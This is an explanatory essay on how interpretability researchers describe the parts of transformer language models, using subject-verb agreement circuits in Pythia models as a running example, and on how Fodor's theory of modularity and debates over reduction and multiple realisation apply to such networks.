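# Modular and neural-level descriptions of the components inside AI systems

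## The parts of a neural network and four ways of naming them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on data until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows, so interpretability researchers try to work them out afterwards. To explain a network, they need a component vocabulary, which is a set of terms for its parts. Four vocabularies are in common use. Researchers can describe a network by its behaviour alone; by modules, which are large functional parts such as a "language system"; by features, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for a property of the input or a step of the computation; or by neurons, which are the small units that the network's designers built in.

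Philosophers have long disputed the same choice for minds and brains. In machine learning, opinion has shifted more than once. Early studies often examined single neurons, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers moved on to learned features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) then reported that explanations built from neurons can be as compact as those built from features.

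### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of less common ones. Pythia-70m, a small open model that researchers often study, has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*). The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the stream to a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and at any depth it is the sum of the original vector and everything that earlier layers have added.

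Each layer adds to the stream through two kinds of component. Attention heads are the only components that move information from one token's stream to another's. For every token, a head computes a query, a key and a value from the stream. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with its own key and the key of each earlier token. It turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, which determine how much the head draws from each token. It then uses those weights to average the values, which contain the information to be moved. A final matrix converts the average into a vector, which the head adds to the current token's stream.

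The other component is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token's stream separately. It is a bank of neurons. Neuron *i* has a fixed input vector kᵢ and "reads" the stream x by taking the dot product of the two, a single number that is large when x points the way kᵢ points. A nonlinear function φ then bends that number, typically pushing negative values to zero or close to it. The result is the neuron's activation:

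aᵢ = φ(x·kᵢ + bᵢ), where bᵢ is a constant.

The neuron then adds aᵢvᵢ to the stream, where vᵢ is an output vector that stays the same for every input. The MLP's output is therefore the sum a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … plus a constant vector. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses this form to treat each neuron as a candidate unit of meaning. The idea goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which conjectured that kᵢ matches a pattern in the text and vᵢ favours the tokens that tend to follow it.

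Many newer models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the stream. Its activation can then be strongly positive or strongly negative, and a negative activation subtracts the neuron's output vector from the stream instead of adding it. The two signs, or poles, of one neuron can have opposite effects. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) describes a neuron in Google's Gemma that promotes plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when it is negative.

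A mixture of experts is a variant with many separate MLPs in a layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes its use in DeepSeek-V3. A router, itself a small trained function, scores these "experts" for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest. "Expert" is an engineer's label, and experiments are needed to determine whether any expert specializes in a particular subject.

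After the last layer, the model compares the final token's stream with a vector for every token in the vocabulary to get a probability for each possible next token.

### One verb in four vocabularies

Given "The keys on the cabinet", a competent model continues with "are". The nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular, so copying its number would give the wrong verb. Information about "keys" has to reach the stream of "cabinet", where the model makes its prediction.

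In behavioural terms, the model gets subject–verb agreement right. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tested this in Pythia-1b, which has 128 attention heads and 131,072 MLP neurons, using pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". They counted a pair as correct only if the model preferred "is" after the singular subject and "are" after the plural. The trained model got 94.8% of pairs right, and its errors came where the intervening noun differed in number from the subject. Early in training, the model preferred singular verbs whatever the subject. Scoring each sentence separately would have marked half its answers correct at that stage, but it got under 2% of pairs right.

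A modular account refers to a grammar system, or to an agreement system within it. A module, in the loose sense, is a group of units that together perform one function and are at least partly separate from the rest. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the word in a much stricter sense. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for such groups in seven models. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they picked out the 1% of units that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Different kinds of agreement, such as subject with verb or "these" with "keys", shared 15% to 23% of their units with each other and 6% to 8% with other grammatical phenomena.

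They then ablated the units. Ablation removes a unit's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input. Zeroing the top 1% of units for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for a random 1%. This is decent evidence of functional specialisation, meaning that some units matter much more for one kind of task than for others. However, "system" still seems a strong word for sets that share less than a quarter of their members, and the ablation had little effect in one of the seven models.

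The explanation in the feature vocabulary is that the stream of "keys" contains a plural direction, which later components detect. Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for such a direction using sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rebuild the first one's activations from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary. In Pythia-70m they found entries that they labeled "plural noun" and "generate a plural verb". Removing these entries from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it produce plural ones. The corresponding singular features worked less well. Solinsky and Pakhomov infer that the model marks plurals and treats an unmarked noun as singular.

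Neural-level descriptions identify particular units. Yao and colleagues traced most of the signal in Pythia-1b to 18 neurons and a single attention head. Ten neurons act at the subject, where they fire strongly for plural nouns and respond to singular nouns much as they do to words that are not nouns. The head, in layer 13, carries the signal to the last token, where the other eight neurons adjust the verb, some towards the correct form and some away from it. Researchers call such a structure a circuit, meaning a small part of the network's computational graph that they claim carries out one task. The graph's nodes are components, and its edges are the flow of information between them.

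Yao and colleagues tested the circuit by measuring the agreement gap, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the right verb and that of the wrong one. The gap was +3.48 on unaltered sentences and fell by 78%, to +0.76, when they set the circuit's activations to their averages. They also used activation patching, which means replacing a unit's activation on one input with its activation on another and observing the change in output. Patching in activations from the partner sentence, whose subject differs in grammatical number, moved the gap to −2.29. This was 83% of the way from +3.48 to −3.48, the value that changing the subject itself would have produced.

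These effects are large for so few units, but the researchers chose some of the neurons by hand and do not claim the circuit is the complete mechanism. A second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal. Larger models may need more parts. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues needed about a hundred neurons to control agreement.

The vocabularies overlap more than their names suggest. The "neural" circuit includes an attention head that contributes almost entirely through one direction out of 256, and that direction is a feature by any ordinary definition. The neurons that fire for plurals but not for singulars also fit the marked-plural pattern that Solinsky and Pakhomov found with features in a smaller model of the same family. Two accounts of the same event can both be true, and their supporters disagree about which parts are worth naming.

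### What designers fix and what researchers must find

Engineers decide how many layers, heads and neurons a transformer has before training starts. Modules and features, if they emerge at all, do so during training, and researchers have to discover them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that neurons, heads and layers all fail to divide a network "at its joints", so they may be the wrong units for explaining it. The best-known obstacle to using neurons is that some are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite a neuron in an image classifier that fired for lipstick and for wild boars. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Barez and colleagues caution that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, since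 they can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

The weights do not settle what a network's parts are, even though researchers can inspect every weight in an open model. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* says that the mathematics of a trained network is fully understood, but the reasons it produces the observed behaviour are not. This is partly because one computation has many equivalent descriptions. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Suppose a network encodes "noun" as (1, 0, 0) and "singular" as (0, 1, 0). A change of coordinates could turn these into (0.5, −3, 2) and (1.5, 7, 4) without affecting the model's behaviour, but no single coordinate would then have a meaning of its own.

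Unlike residual-stream coordinates, MLP neurons form what researchers call a privileged basis. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation there would generally change the computation. When Arora and colleagues built agreement circuits from neuron activations, the circuits were about a hundred times smaller than those they built from the coordinates of the MLP's output. This is a reason to treat neurons as units that doesn't apply to residual-stream coordinates, which Kryvosheieva and colleagues used as units in their main experiments. It does not guarantee that a neuron has a meaning anyone can state.

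*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) observes that learned features are not a unique decomposition of a network's activity, so any mechanism described in terms of them is underdetermined. Researchers also use the word "feature" for different things, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, dictionary entries and circuit nodes among them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) draws on the philosophy of mind to distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The plural direction is a vehicle, something inside the network that one can remove or insert, and its content is that there is more than one key.

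Researchers also cannot avoid the choice by letting an algorithm find the parts. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even unsupervised methods come with assumptions about which components to study. Williams and colleagues conclude that the search for one true decomposition may be a mistake. Biologists study organs, cells or molecules depending on the problem, without holding that only one of these is real. This seems right, but a researcher's purposes do not determine whether a claim about the chosen parts is true, such as the claim that averaging out a given set of neurons removes 78% of the agreement gap.

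### Marr's levels

Talk of "levels" often confuses this choice with another one. David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, proposed that a full account of any information-processing system has three levels. The task level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithm level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers how the physical or software medium realises them. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) propose using these levels as a framework for studying language models. For subject-verb agreement, the task is to choose the verb form that fits the subject. One algorithm is to record the subject's number, carry it to the position where the model predicts the verb, and favour the matching form. The heads and neurons of Pythia-1b implement this algorithm.

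Task, algorithm and implementation answer different questions about the same component, and those questions apply to components of every size. They therefore don't correspond to behaviour, features and neurons, which differ in size. Larger parts of a network are made of smaller ones, but an implementation is not a piece of an algorithm. The layer-13 head, for example, has a task (fetching the subject's number), an algorithm (matching queries to keys, then copying values) and an implementation in particular matrices.

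The implementation can also change while the parts stay the same size. Early in Pythia-1b's training, two heads in layer 15 handled agreement. Later the layer-13 head handled most of it, with little change in accuracy. Yao and colleagues describe earlier research that found the algorithm can also stay stable while the components that implement it change.

We can't use Marr's scheme to choose a vocabulary either, because someone has to propose informative parts before its levels are useful. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that without some interpretation, the levels apply to a trained network only trivially: the representations are whatever vectors it contains, and the algorithm is the entire calculation from input to output.

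### Three questions for any vocabulary

A vocabulary is worth adopting if it makes some explanations shorter, more general or more useful for changing what the network does. These aims can conflict. For example, a list of eighteen neurons and an attention head is short and precise, but it covers only one task in one model. The term "agreement system" is less precise but covers several kinds of agreement in several models.

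A vocabulary for describing a network's parts doesn't explain any result if it fits every possible one. Yao and colleagues tested their circuit on new kinds of sentences, and it worked on relative clauses and natural text but failed on templates with an added adverb. A claim about an agreement system should be testable in a similar way. For example, it would be wrong if the supposed system mattered no more for agreement than a random set of units.

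A description can support predictions that its rivals do not. If different kinds of agreement depend on shared units, then damage that disrupts subject–verb agreement should often also disrupt agreement between "these" and "keys". The 18-neuron circuit gives no reason to expect this, because the researchers identified and tested it only on subjects and verbs. If there is a plural direction, adding it to a singular noun should change the verb. A record of correct answers gives no reason to expect that change.

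## Fodor's conditions for a mental module

The strict sense of "module" comes from the philosophy of mind. In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) revived faculty psychology, the view that a mind contains many fundamentally different kinds of mechanism. He calls a faculty horizontal if it serves every subject matter, as memory and attention would, and vertical if it deals with only one. The anatomist Franz Joseph Gall had proposed vertical faculties around 1800. Fodor's modules are vertical faculties with further properties.

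### Input systems and central systems

Fodor divides the route from the senses to belief into three stages. Transducers in the eye and ear turn light and sound into signals that a computation can use. Input systems infer from those signals what is in the world, such as which objects are in view or which sentence someone has spoken. Central systems use these results to decide what to believe and what to do. Fodor argues that input systems are modules and central systems are not. He counts language as an input system, but by this he means only the process that turns speech sounds into a parsed sentence, not the thinking that may follow.

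He declined to define "module". He listed nine marks instead, and a system counts as modular if it has most of them "to some interesting extent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), an entry last revised in 2025, explains them roughly as follows:

1. Domain specificity: the system deals with a narrow subject matter, such as faces or sentence structure.
2. Mandatory operation: the right stimulus sets it off, whether one likes it or not.
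3. Limited central accessibility: other systems get its output but not its intermediate steps.
4. Fast processing: it finishes in about half a second or less.
5. Informational encapsulation: it cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind, even when that information is relevant.
6. Shallow outputs: its results are cheap to compute and fairly general, "dog" and not "proton".
7. Fixed neural architecture: particular brain circuitry carries it out.
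8. Characteristic breakdown patterns: damage can disable it and leave other abilities largely intact.
9. Characteristic development: it matures in a set order and at a set pace, largely from innate causes.

The marks are not equally important. Encapsulation is more or less essential, and it helps explain several of the others. A system that consults less information has less to search, so it tends to be fast and its outputs tend to take little computation to produce. A system that is insensitive to the organism's desires will run whether or not the organism wants it to. Skansi (2026), in *How the Physical Symbols Systems Hypothesis and the Modularity Hypothesis are Reformulations*, complains that many of the marks are vague or metaphorical. This criticism is fair for shallowness, which even sympathetic readers struggle to define, but much less so for encapsulation.

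### Encapsulation and the Müller-Lyer illusion

In his *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985), Fodor argues that psychologists had failed to distinguish two ways in which a process can be smart: drawing inferences, and taking account of everything the organism knows and wants. Reflexes do neither, so you will blink if an old friend jabs a finger towards your eye, however certain you are that the friend would never touch it. A chess player choosing a move does both. Fodor claims that perception draws inferences without taking account of everything the organism knows and wants. The light reaching the eye leaves open what the scene is, so the visual system has to add information of its own, but it need not have access to everything the person believes.

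Fodor's shortest argument for this is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines are equal in length, but one has fins that point outwards and the other has fins that fold back inwards. The line with the outward fins looks longer. It still looks longer to people who have measured both lines and believe they are equal, and wanting the illusion to stop doesn't help. The visual system does not use the belief, even though it is directly relevant.

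A module is like a special-purpose computer with its own database. Fodor requires that its operations have access only to that database and current sensory input, and that at least some information available to another cognitive process be unavailable to the module. This restriction must come from the general design of the mind, which makes it fairly rigid and permanent, so simply failing to think of a relevant fact does not count as encapsulation.

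The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count information that a system looks up while it works as part of the system's input. Otherwise, every system would be encapsulated, because none would ever go beyond its input. For example, a speech parser takes sound as input and may use its stored grammar, but it is not encapsulated if it also consults what the listener knows about the speaker's job.

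Researchers still dispute whether human perception passes this test. People who watch a video of someone pronouncing "ga", dubbed with the sound "ba", hear "da". Defenders of modules can reply that speech perception is one module that takes input from both eyes and ears. This reply is less convincing for the double flash illusion, in which one flash accompanied by two beeps looks like two flashes, because probably no single specialised system handles both flashes and beeps. Meaning seems to affect hearing too. When a cough replaces the sound just before "eel", listeners hear "wheel" if the word "axle" comes later in the sentence and "peel" if "orange" does.

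Other apparent failures of encapsulation may come from later judgement. In one experiment, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who had thrown a light one. The effect disappeared in a follow-up when researchers told participants to go only by how far away the target looked. A change in someone's final answer therefore doesn't show that the input system changed, and the same caution applies to experiments on neural networks.

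### Why Fodor thought central systems were not modular

Fodor's argument about central systems starts from their job of fixing beliefs. He models this on scientific confirmation and picks out two features of it. The first is isotropy, meaning that anything one knows could turn out to be relevant to anything else. As he puts it, "In principle, our botany constrains our astronomy". *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) quotes a more everyday example from Gregory Currie and Kim Sterelny, who observe that detective stories depend on connecting some remote fact to the question of whom to believe.

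Fodor calls the second feature "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine. How well the evidence supports a hypothesis depends on properties of the whole belief system that can't be worked out by checking beliefs one at a time, such as how simple the system would be with the hypothesis added and how much of it would have to change.

An encapsulated system cannot access most of what the organism believes, so it cannot follow up an arbitrary connection or assess the belief system as a whole. It therefore cannot fix beliefs. If modules must be encapsulated, the central systems that fix beliefs are not modules.

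The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. Skansi denies that belief works like science, arguing that people mostly form beliefs out of habit and look for supporting information afterwards. This is probably true of many beliefs, but the argument requires only that central processes are fairly global, and a habit is global enough if a fact from any subject could overturn it. The more promising reply is to deny that modules must be encapsulated, as most later revisions of the theory do.

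Fodor was pessimistic about psychology's chances of explaining global processes, which may draw on any information. He proposed a mock law that the more global a cognitive process is, the less anybody understands it. He thought that science succeeds where it can isolate relatively simple parts that behave much the same alone as they do in place. Modules meet this condition, but global processes do not. He also expected brain anatomy to reflect limits on the flow of information. If every process had access to all the data, there would be no reason for particular regions to have particular jobs, so neuroscientists would have little to find.

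The second reason is weaker for artificial networks than for brains. Researchers can record and alter every unit of an open model, so they can experiment on a global process even if no region is dedicated to it. The first reason still applies, because if no part of a network's reasoning behaves the same in isolation, a list of parts will not explain that reasoning well, however complete the recordings are.

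### Massive modularity and neural reuse

The massive modularity hypothesis holds that the whole mind is modular, including the systems for reasoning and planning. Evolutionary psychologists proposed it, and the philosopher Peter Carruthers gave the most thorough version in 2006. It avoids Fodor's argument by redefining "module". For Carruthers, a module may use some outside information as long as it cannot use all of it. He calls this "wide-scope" encapsulation, although such a system counts as unencapsulated in Fodor's sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he ultimately requires only that damage can disable a module separately and that other systems cannot monitor its internal steps. H. Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban loosen the definition further, requiring only functional specialisation.

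In his best-known argument, Carruthers treats modules as parts that can be modified separately. Evolution builds complex systems gradually, and a change to one part is less likely to be fatal if the others keep working as before. Complex organisms, and their minds, should therefore consist of components that selection can alter one at a time. James Woodward and Fiona Cowie replied that many biological traits do not vary independently. The mechanisms that give us two lungs depend on those that make the body symmetrical, and developmental constraints seem to prevent one brain area from changing size on its own. Carruthers's definition also requires that the workings of modules be hidden from one another, which would not follow even if the parts were separately modifiable.

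He also argues that each mental system must lack access to some information, because a system that had to consult everything would never finish computing. Richard Samuels pointed out that this confuses access with use, since someone can have access to a whole library and consult only two books. This distinction matters a lot for transformers.

Fodor objected that a wholly modular mind would need something to send each input to the right module. This sorter would have to handle every subject, so it would not be domain specific. Barrett answered that no sorter is necessary. Input systems could post their results in a shared workspace, and each specialised system could respond to the items that fit it, much as an enzyme binds only to certain molecules.

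Neural reuse is an anatomical challenge to both camps. Michael Anderson argues that most sizeable regions of the cortex take part in tasks from several domains. The fusiform face area, once thought to be dedicated to faces, also responds to cars and birds, and Broca's area contributes to recognising actions as well as producing speech. John Zerilli concludes that the brain units that damage can disable separately have little in common with the modules of psychology.

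This evidence weighs against fixed, dedicated circuitry, which is one of the nine marks, but it doesn't settle whether functions are separate. Anderson allows that a system could be domain specific and encapsulated while sharing brain regions with other systems, just as two programs can run on the same chip without access to each other's files.

Some of the disagreement is verbal, because so many definitions are in use. David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz argue that supporters of massive modularity use the term "modularity" to mean functional specialisation, while opponents use it to mean encapsulation. Jonathan Egeland replies that many on both sides care mainly about domain specificity. Definitions also vary in AI. *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025) reports that some AI researchers require modules to be domain specific and encapsulated, while others implicitly expect a regular, repeating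 structure. A transformer's identically structured layers might count as modules by that last standard, regardless of their function.

### The nine marks in a transformer

Fodor was writing about organisms, so applying his marks to a language model takes some inference. Experiments bear on domain specificity, fixed architecture and breakdown patterns, although the researchers were measuring specialisation rather than testing for Fodorian modules. The verdicts on the other six marks, and on image encoders, are inferences from how these systems work.

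Encapsulation fails by default because all the components share the residual stream, and nothing in the design reserves one body of information for one group of components. If an early component adds the information that a passage is about sheep farming, that information goes into the same vector that a later grammar neuron reads. Attention widens access further because a head can draw on any earlier token.

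A neuron ignores most of the information in the stream. Its activation depends on the dot product x·kᵢ, so adding some information as a direction d changes that product by d·kᵢ, which is zero if d is perpendicular to kᵢ. Training could therefore make a group of neurons insensitive to a whole subject, provided that no component in between converts d into something the group responds to. Since the weights stay fixed after training, this insensitivity could be about as permanent as Fodor requires. But the architecture gives no reason to expect it, so researchers would have to demonstrate it for each group. A small d·kᵢ on one set of inputs may only mean that the neurons have access to the information but don't use it on those inputs.

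Skansi suggests that a selective mechanism like attention might make modules unnecessary. Attention lets a network focus on a few relevant items without fixed barriers, which would serve part of the purpose Carruthers wanted modules for. But it doesn't provide encapsulation, because an attention head that gives a token almost no weight in one sentence can give it a large weight in the next.

The order of the layers prevents a component from using anything that later layers compute during the same pass, so early layers cannot access facts that the model retrieves only in its middle layers. But this restriction applies equally to everything in a layer, so it doesn't separate grammar from arithmetic, or any other function from another. On the whole, a transformer looks more like Barrett's shared workspace, where specialised parts respond to any input that fits them, than like a set of input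 systems as Fodor describes them.

Domain specificity can be a matter of degree. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) identified the most important neurons for 46 tasks in six models. Tasks from the same domain, such as language or physical reasoning, shared about four times as many of these neurons as tasks from different domains. Fodor's own examples of domains are narrower, closer to sentence parsing than to language as a whole. A single model that does everything can still have domain-specific parts. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) points out that one could join two unrelated networks into a larger one and keep them completely separate inside it. The paper acknowledges that this could make modularity trivial, which is a good reason to require measurements.

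Han and colleagues' results also support a modest version of fixed architecture. Neurons for different domains lie mostly in the same middle and late layers, but the domains share few neurons, and only language neurons are common in the early layers. A trained model uses the same weights each time, so these locations are stable. They can change during training, as the shift between agreement heads in Pythia-1b showed.

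The evidence for breakdown patterns is better still. When Han and colleagues disrupted the top neurons for one task, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Selective damage is possible even where individual neurons are not specialised, as one would expect from Anderson's position. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, on eleven cognitive tasks, including responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli was stronger.

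In networks with one common type of nonlinearity, removing sets of neurons could not disable either task without also damaging the other, so the score for selective damage was 0.00. Saha and colleagues then searched for a rotation of the activity that would separate the tasks. Removing the resulting groups of directions raised the score to 0.37, and a looser transformation raised it to 0.47. The researchers report a similar separation of syntax from meaning in language models, but they tested it by checking which sentences lay close together in each group of directions, which is weaker evidence than damage to performance.

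Mandatory operation is almost too easy to satisfy, because every layer of a standard transformer runs on every token. A router in a mixture of experts leaves some experts idle, but it does so automatically. A more informative test would be whether a supposed grammar system still computes whether a noun is singular or plural when the prompt tells the model to ignore grammar.

Speed is also unhelpful, because each token passes through the same number of layers whether the task is easy or hard. The nearest equivalent to Fodor's contrast between fast and slow processing is between a result that appears after a few layers and one that requires the model to write out a long chain of reasoning. The condition that modules have shallow outputs could likewise be met by degree. "This noun is plural" takes little computation and is general in the way Fodor had in mind, unlike a conclusion about the plot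 of a novel.

Components of AI models only partly meet the condition of limited central accessibility. Later components receive what a neuron adds to the residual stream but have no direct access to the calculation that produced it. When a computation takes several layers, however, its intermediate results usually pass through the stream, where any later component could read them. Fodor's criterion was availability to consciousness and explicit report, so whether the model can report these results in words is a separate question, and one closer to what he meant.

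Fodor's developmental mark covers both a typical order of development and innateness. Training may well follow a typical order, and Pythia-1b preferred singular verbs for a time before it learned agreement. Innateness applies little, because the weights usually start out random and everything specific to language comes from the data. A transformer can therefore have several of Fodor's marks to an interesting extent and still lack the one he considered most important.

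### Image encoders as input systems

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) distinguishes modularity that engineers build into an architecture from modularity that emerges in training. Built-in modularity can bring a system much closer to meeting Fodor's conditions. For example, some language models accept images through an encoder, a separate network that engineers have trained beforehand. The encoder turns the pixels into a series of vectors, which the language model processes alongside the vectors for words.

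In the simplest arrangement, the encoder receives only the image. Its weights act as its private database, and it has no access to the prompt or to anything the language model has learned, so it satisfies both of Fodor's conditions. If a user shows the system the Müller-Lyer figure and adds that the lines are equal, the encoder's output will be the same as it would have been without the remark, because the remark cannot reach it. The system's answer may well change, but that change happens in the language model, like the later judgements of the people who threw the heavy ball.

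The encoder also runs automatically and passes on only its outputs, as an input system should. But a general image encoder covers the whole of vision, whereas Fodor expected separate modules for colour, shape and faces. If engineers trained it on images with captions, language has also influenced how it processes images. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar dispute about people, whose susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion varies with the culture they grew up in. One response is that experience can shape a visual system over the years without giving it access to current beliefs, and the same could be true of the encoder. Designs that let the text affect image processing from the start lose this kind of encapsulation.

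### Observations that would decide the matter

Researchers would have to look for encapsulation inside the language model itself. They could take a group of neurons that seems to detect plural subjects and give the model the text "The farmer had only one sheep left. The sheep near the barn". The word "sheep" has the same form in the singular and the plural, so grammar alone doesn't determine the verb, but the first sentence makes "is" the right choice. If they then changed "only one" to "twenty", the right choice would become "are". If the activations of the plural neurons also changed, the neurons would be using information about the farm and wouldn't belong to an encapsulated grammar system. If the activations stayed the same and other components corrected the verb, that would be evidence for encapsulation.

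One such result would be weak evidence. The researchers would also need to show that information about the number of sheep had reached the stream by the layer where the plural neurons read it, and that some other component used it. Otherwise the neurons might fail to respond to that information only because a later layer computes it. The researchers would then need to repeat the test with other kinds of relevant information. The most persuasive finding would be similar to the Müller-Lyer illusion, with a group of units that keeps producing the same error even though the rest of the model demonstrably has the information that would correct it.

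Selective damage cannot replace these tests. Disabling a group of neurons can show that a network depends on them for one kind of task, but not what information they were able to use. Similarly, a hospital that loses its only radiologist can no longer interpret scans, but the radiologist may have had access to every patient's file. Failing to find specialised neurons would not rule out a Fodorian module, since the separation might lie in directions in activation space that each involve many neurons.

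## Whether descriptions of mind reduce to descriptions of neurons

Fodor's conditions concern the information a module can use and don't specify what the module is made of. A module consists of nerve cells in a brain and of attention heads and MLP neurons in a transformer. Fodor opposed the reductive view that a full account of the neurons would make talk of modules, beliefs or grammar redundant. He thought that every mental event is a physical event, but that psychology has its own categories and laws, which neuroscience will neither absorb nor replace.

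### Identity, derivation and replacement

The most direct reductive view is type identity theory, which the philosophers U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart defended in the 1950s. It holds that each type of mental state is a type of brain state, much as lightning is a type of electrical discharge. The usual example is that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre. Most opponents of reduction accept a weaker claim, token identity, which holds that each particular mental event, such as this morning's headache, is a particular event in the brain. Type identity adds that pain is the same kind of neural event wherever it occurs.

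Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961) treats reduction as a relation between theories. One theory reduces to another if its laws follow logically from the other's. The two theories often use different terms, so the derivation also needs bridge laws to connect them. Gases are the standard case. If a gas is a swarm of tiny particles, mechanics gives

pV = (2/3)NE,

where p is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules and E their average kinetic energy. Temperature doesn't appear. But the bridge law E = (3/2)kT connects average energy to temperature T through a constant k, and substituting it gives pV = NkT, the ordinary gas law. To reduce psychology in the same way, one would need a bridge law for every psychological term, such as "believes that the train is late", and then a derivation of psychology's laws from those of neuroscience.

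Some theories never reduce to more basic ones because they are false. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Paul Churchland treats everyday psychology as a shared theory of the law-like relations between people's circumstances, inner states and behaviour. He complains that it explains little about sleep, memory or mental illness and has hardly advanced since the ancient Greeks. He and Patricia Churchland expected neuroscience to replace at least some mental categories instead of finding neural counterparts for them.

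Eliminativism is the claim that some category of things in a theory does not exist. People once blamed witches for local disasters, and when they found better explanations, they stopped believing in witches instead of looking for something witches reduce to. But a bad theory can still be about real things. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) points out that Copernicus and Galileo showed that Ptolemy was wrong about the planets, without showing that planets don't exist. Chemists and physicists, however, gave up phlogiston and caloric, the fluid that was supposed to be heat. The paper acknowledges that philosophers have no general rule for telling the two outcomes apart, so they have to judge how different the old and new categories seem.

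Interpretability researchers face the same judgement when different kinds of grammatical agreement share only some of their units. They can revise their idea of the agreement system or conclude that there is no such system.

### Multiple realisation

Hilary Putnam raised the best-known objection to type identity in 1967. An octopus can presumably feel pain, but its nervous system is very different from ours. His argument runs roughly as follows:

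1. Creatures with very different nervous systems can be in the same type of mental state.
2. If that mental type were identical to a neural type, all of these creatures would share the neural type.
3. They share no suitable neural type.
4. So the mental type is not identical to any neural type.

Putnam's alternative was functionalism, which defines pain by what typically causes it and what it typically brings about.

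Fodor's "Special Sciences" (1974) extended the argument to Nagel's bridge laws, and to every science above basic physics. Economists have laws about money, but money can be coins, banknotes, shell beads or entries in a bank's computer. A physicist who tried to describe every exchange of money would end up with an open-ended list of "this arrangement, or that one, or that one". Fodor argued from such cases:

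1. A science's laws relate its kinds, which are the categories it can generalise about.
2. A kind in a higher-level science typically corresponds to a long disjunction of physical arrangements.
3. That disjunction is not a kind in physics, so no physical law mentions it.
4. Reduction requires bridge laws that match kinds with kinds.
5. So the higher-level sciences do not, in general, reduce to physics, even though every event they describe is physical.

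William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that the multiple realisation argument gets much of its appeal from describing mental states coarsely ("pain") and brain states finely, which makes one mental state seem to go with many neural ones. The same objection applies to transformers. The shift between agreement heads during Pythia-1b's training counts as a new realisation if one distinguishes heads by their weights, but not if one distinguishes them by what they do, since both arrangements used attention to carry the subject's number forward. The strength of evidence for multiple realisation therefore depends on the reasons for choosing a particular level of detail.

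### Kim's replies

Jaegwon Kim accepted that mental states have many realisations but denied that this blocks reduction. Bridge laws can be local, so one law might connect pain in humans with one neural state, and another might connect pain in octopuses with a different state. Psychology could then be reduced species by species.

Kim also argued that Fodor's second and third premises threaten psychology itself. Jade is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If a geologist tests a thousand samples of jade and they all happen to be jadeite, the geologist learns little about nephrite. If the realisations of pain had as little in common, studying human pain would teach us equally little about pain in an octopus, and there would be no general science of pain to protect from reduction. Fodor replied in 1997 that higher-level sciences plainly find reliable regularities across very different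 physical systems, though he admitted he did not know why.

There is at least a partial answer for artificial networks. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) cites Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's principle that systems which perform complex tasks efficiently should converge in how they function. If so, training pressure could explain why the same generalisations hold across different models. But this pressure is weaker on easy tasks, which networks can solve in many ways, so a claim that models agree needs evidence from each model.

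Much circuit research is local reduction of the kind Kim described. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1b, for example, amounts to a bridge law for "uses the subject's number" that is valid in one model. Other models may each need their own bridge laws.

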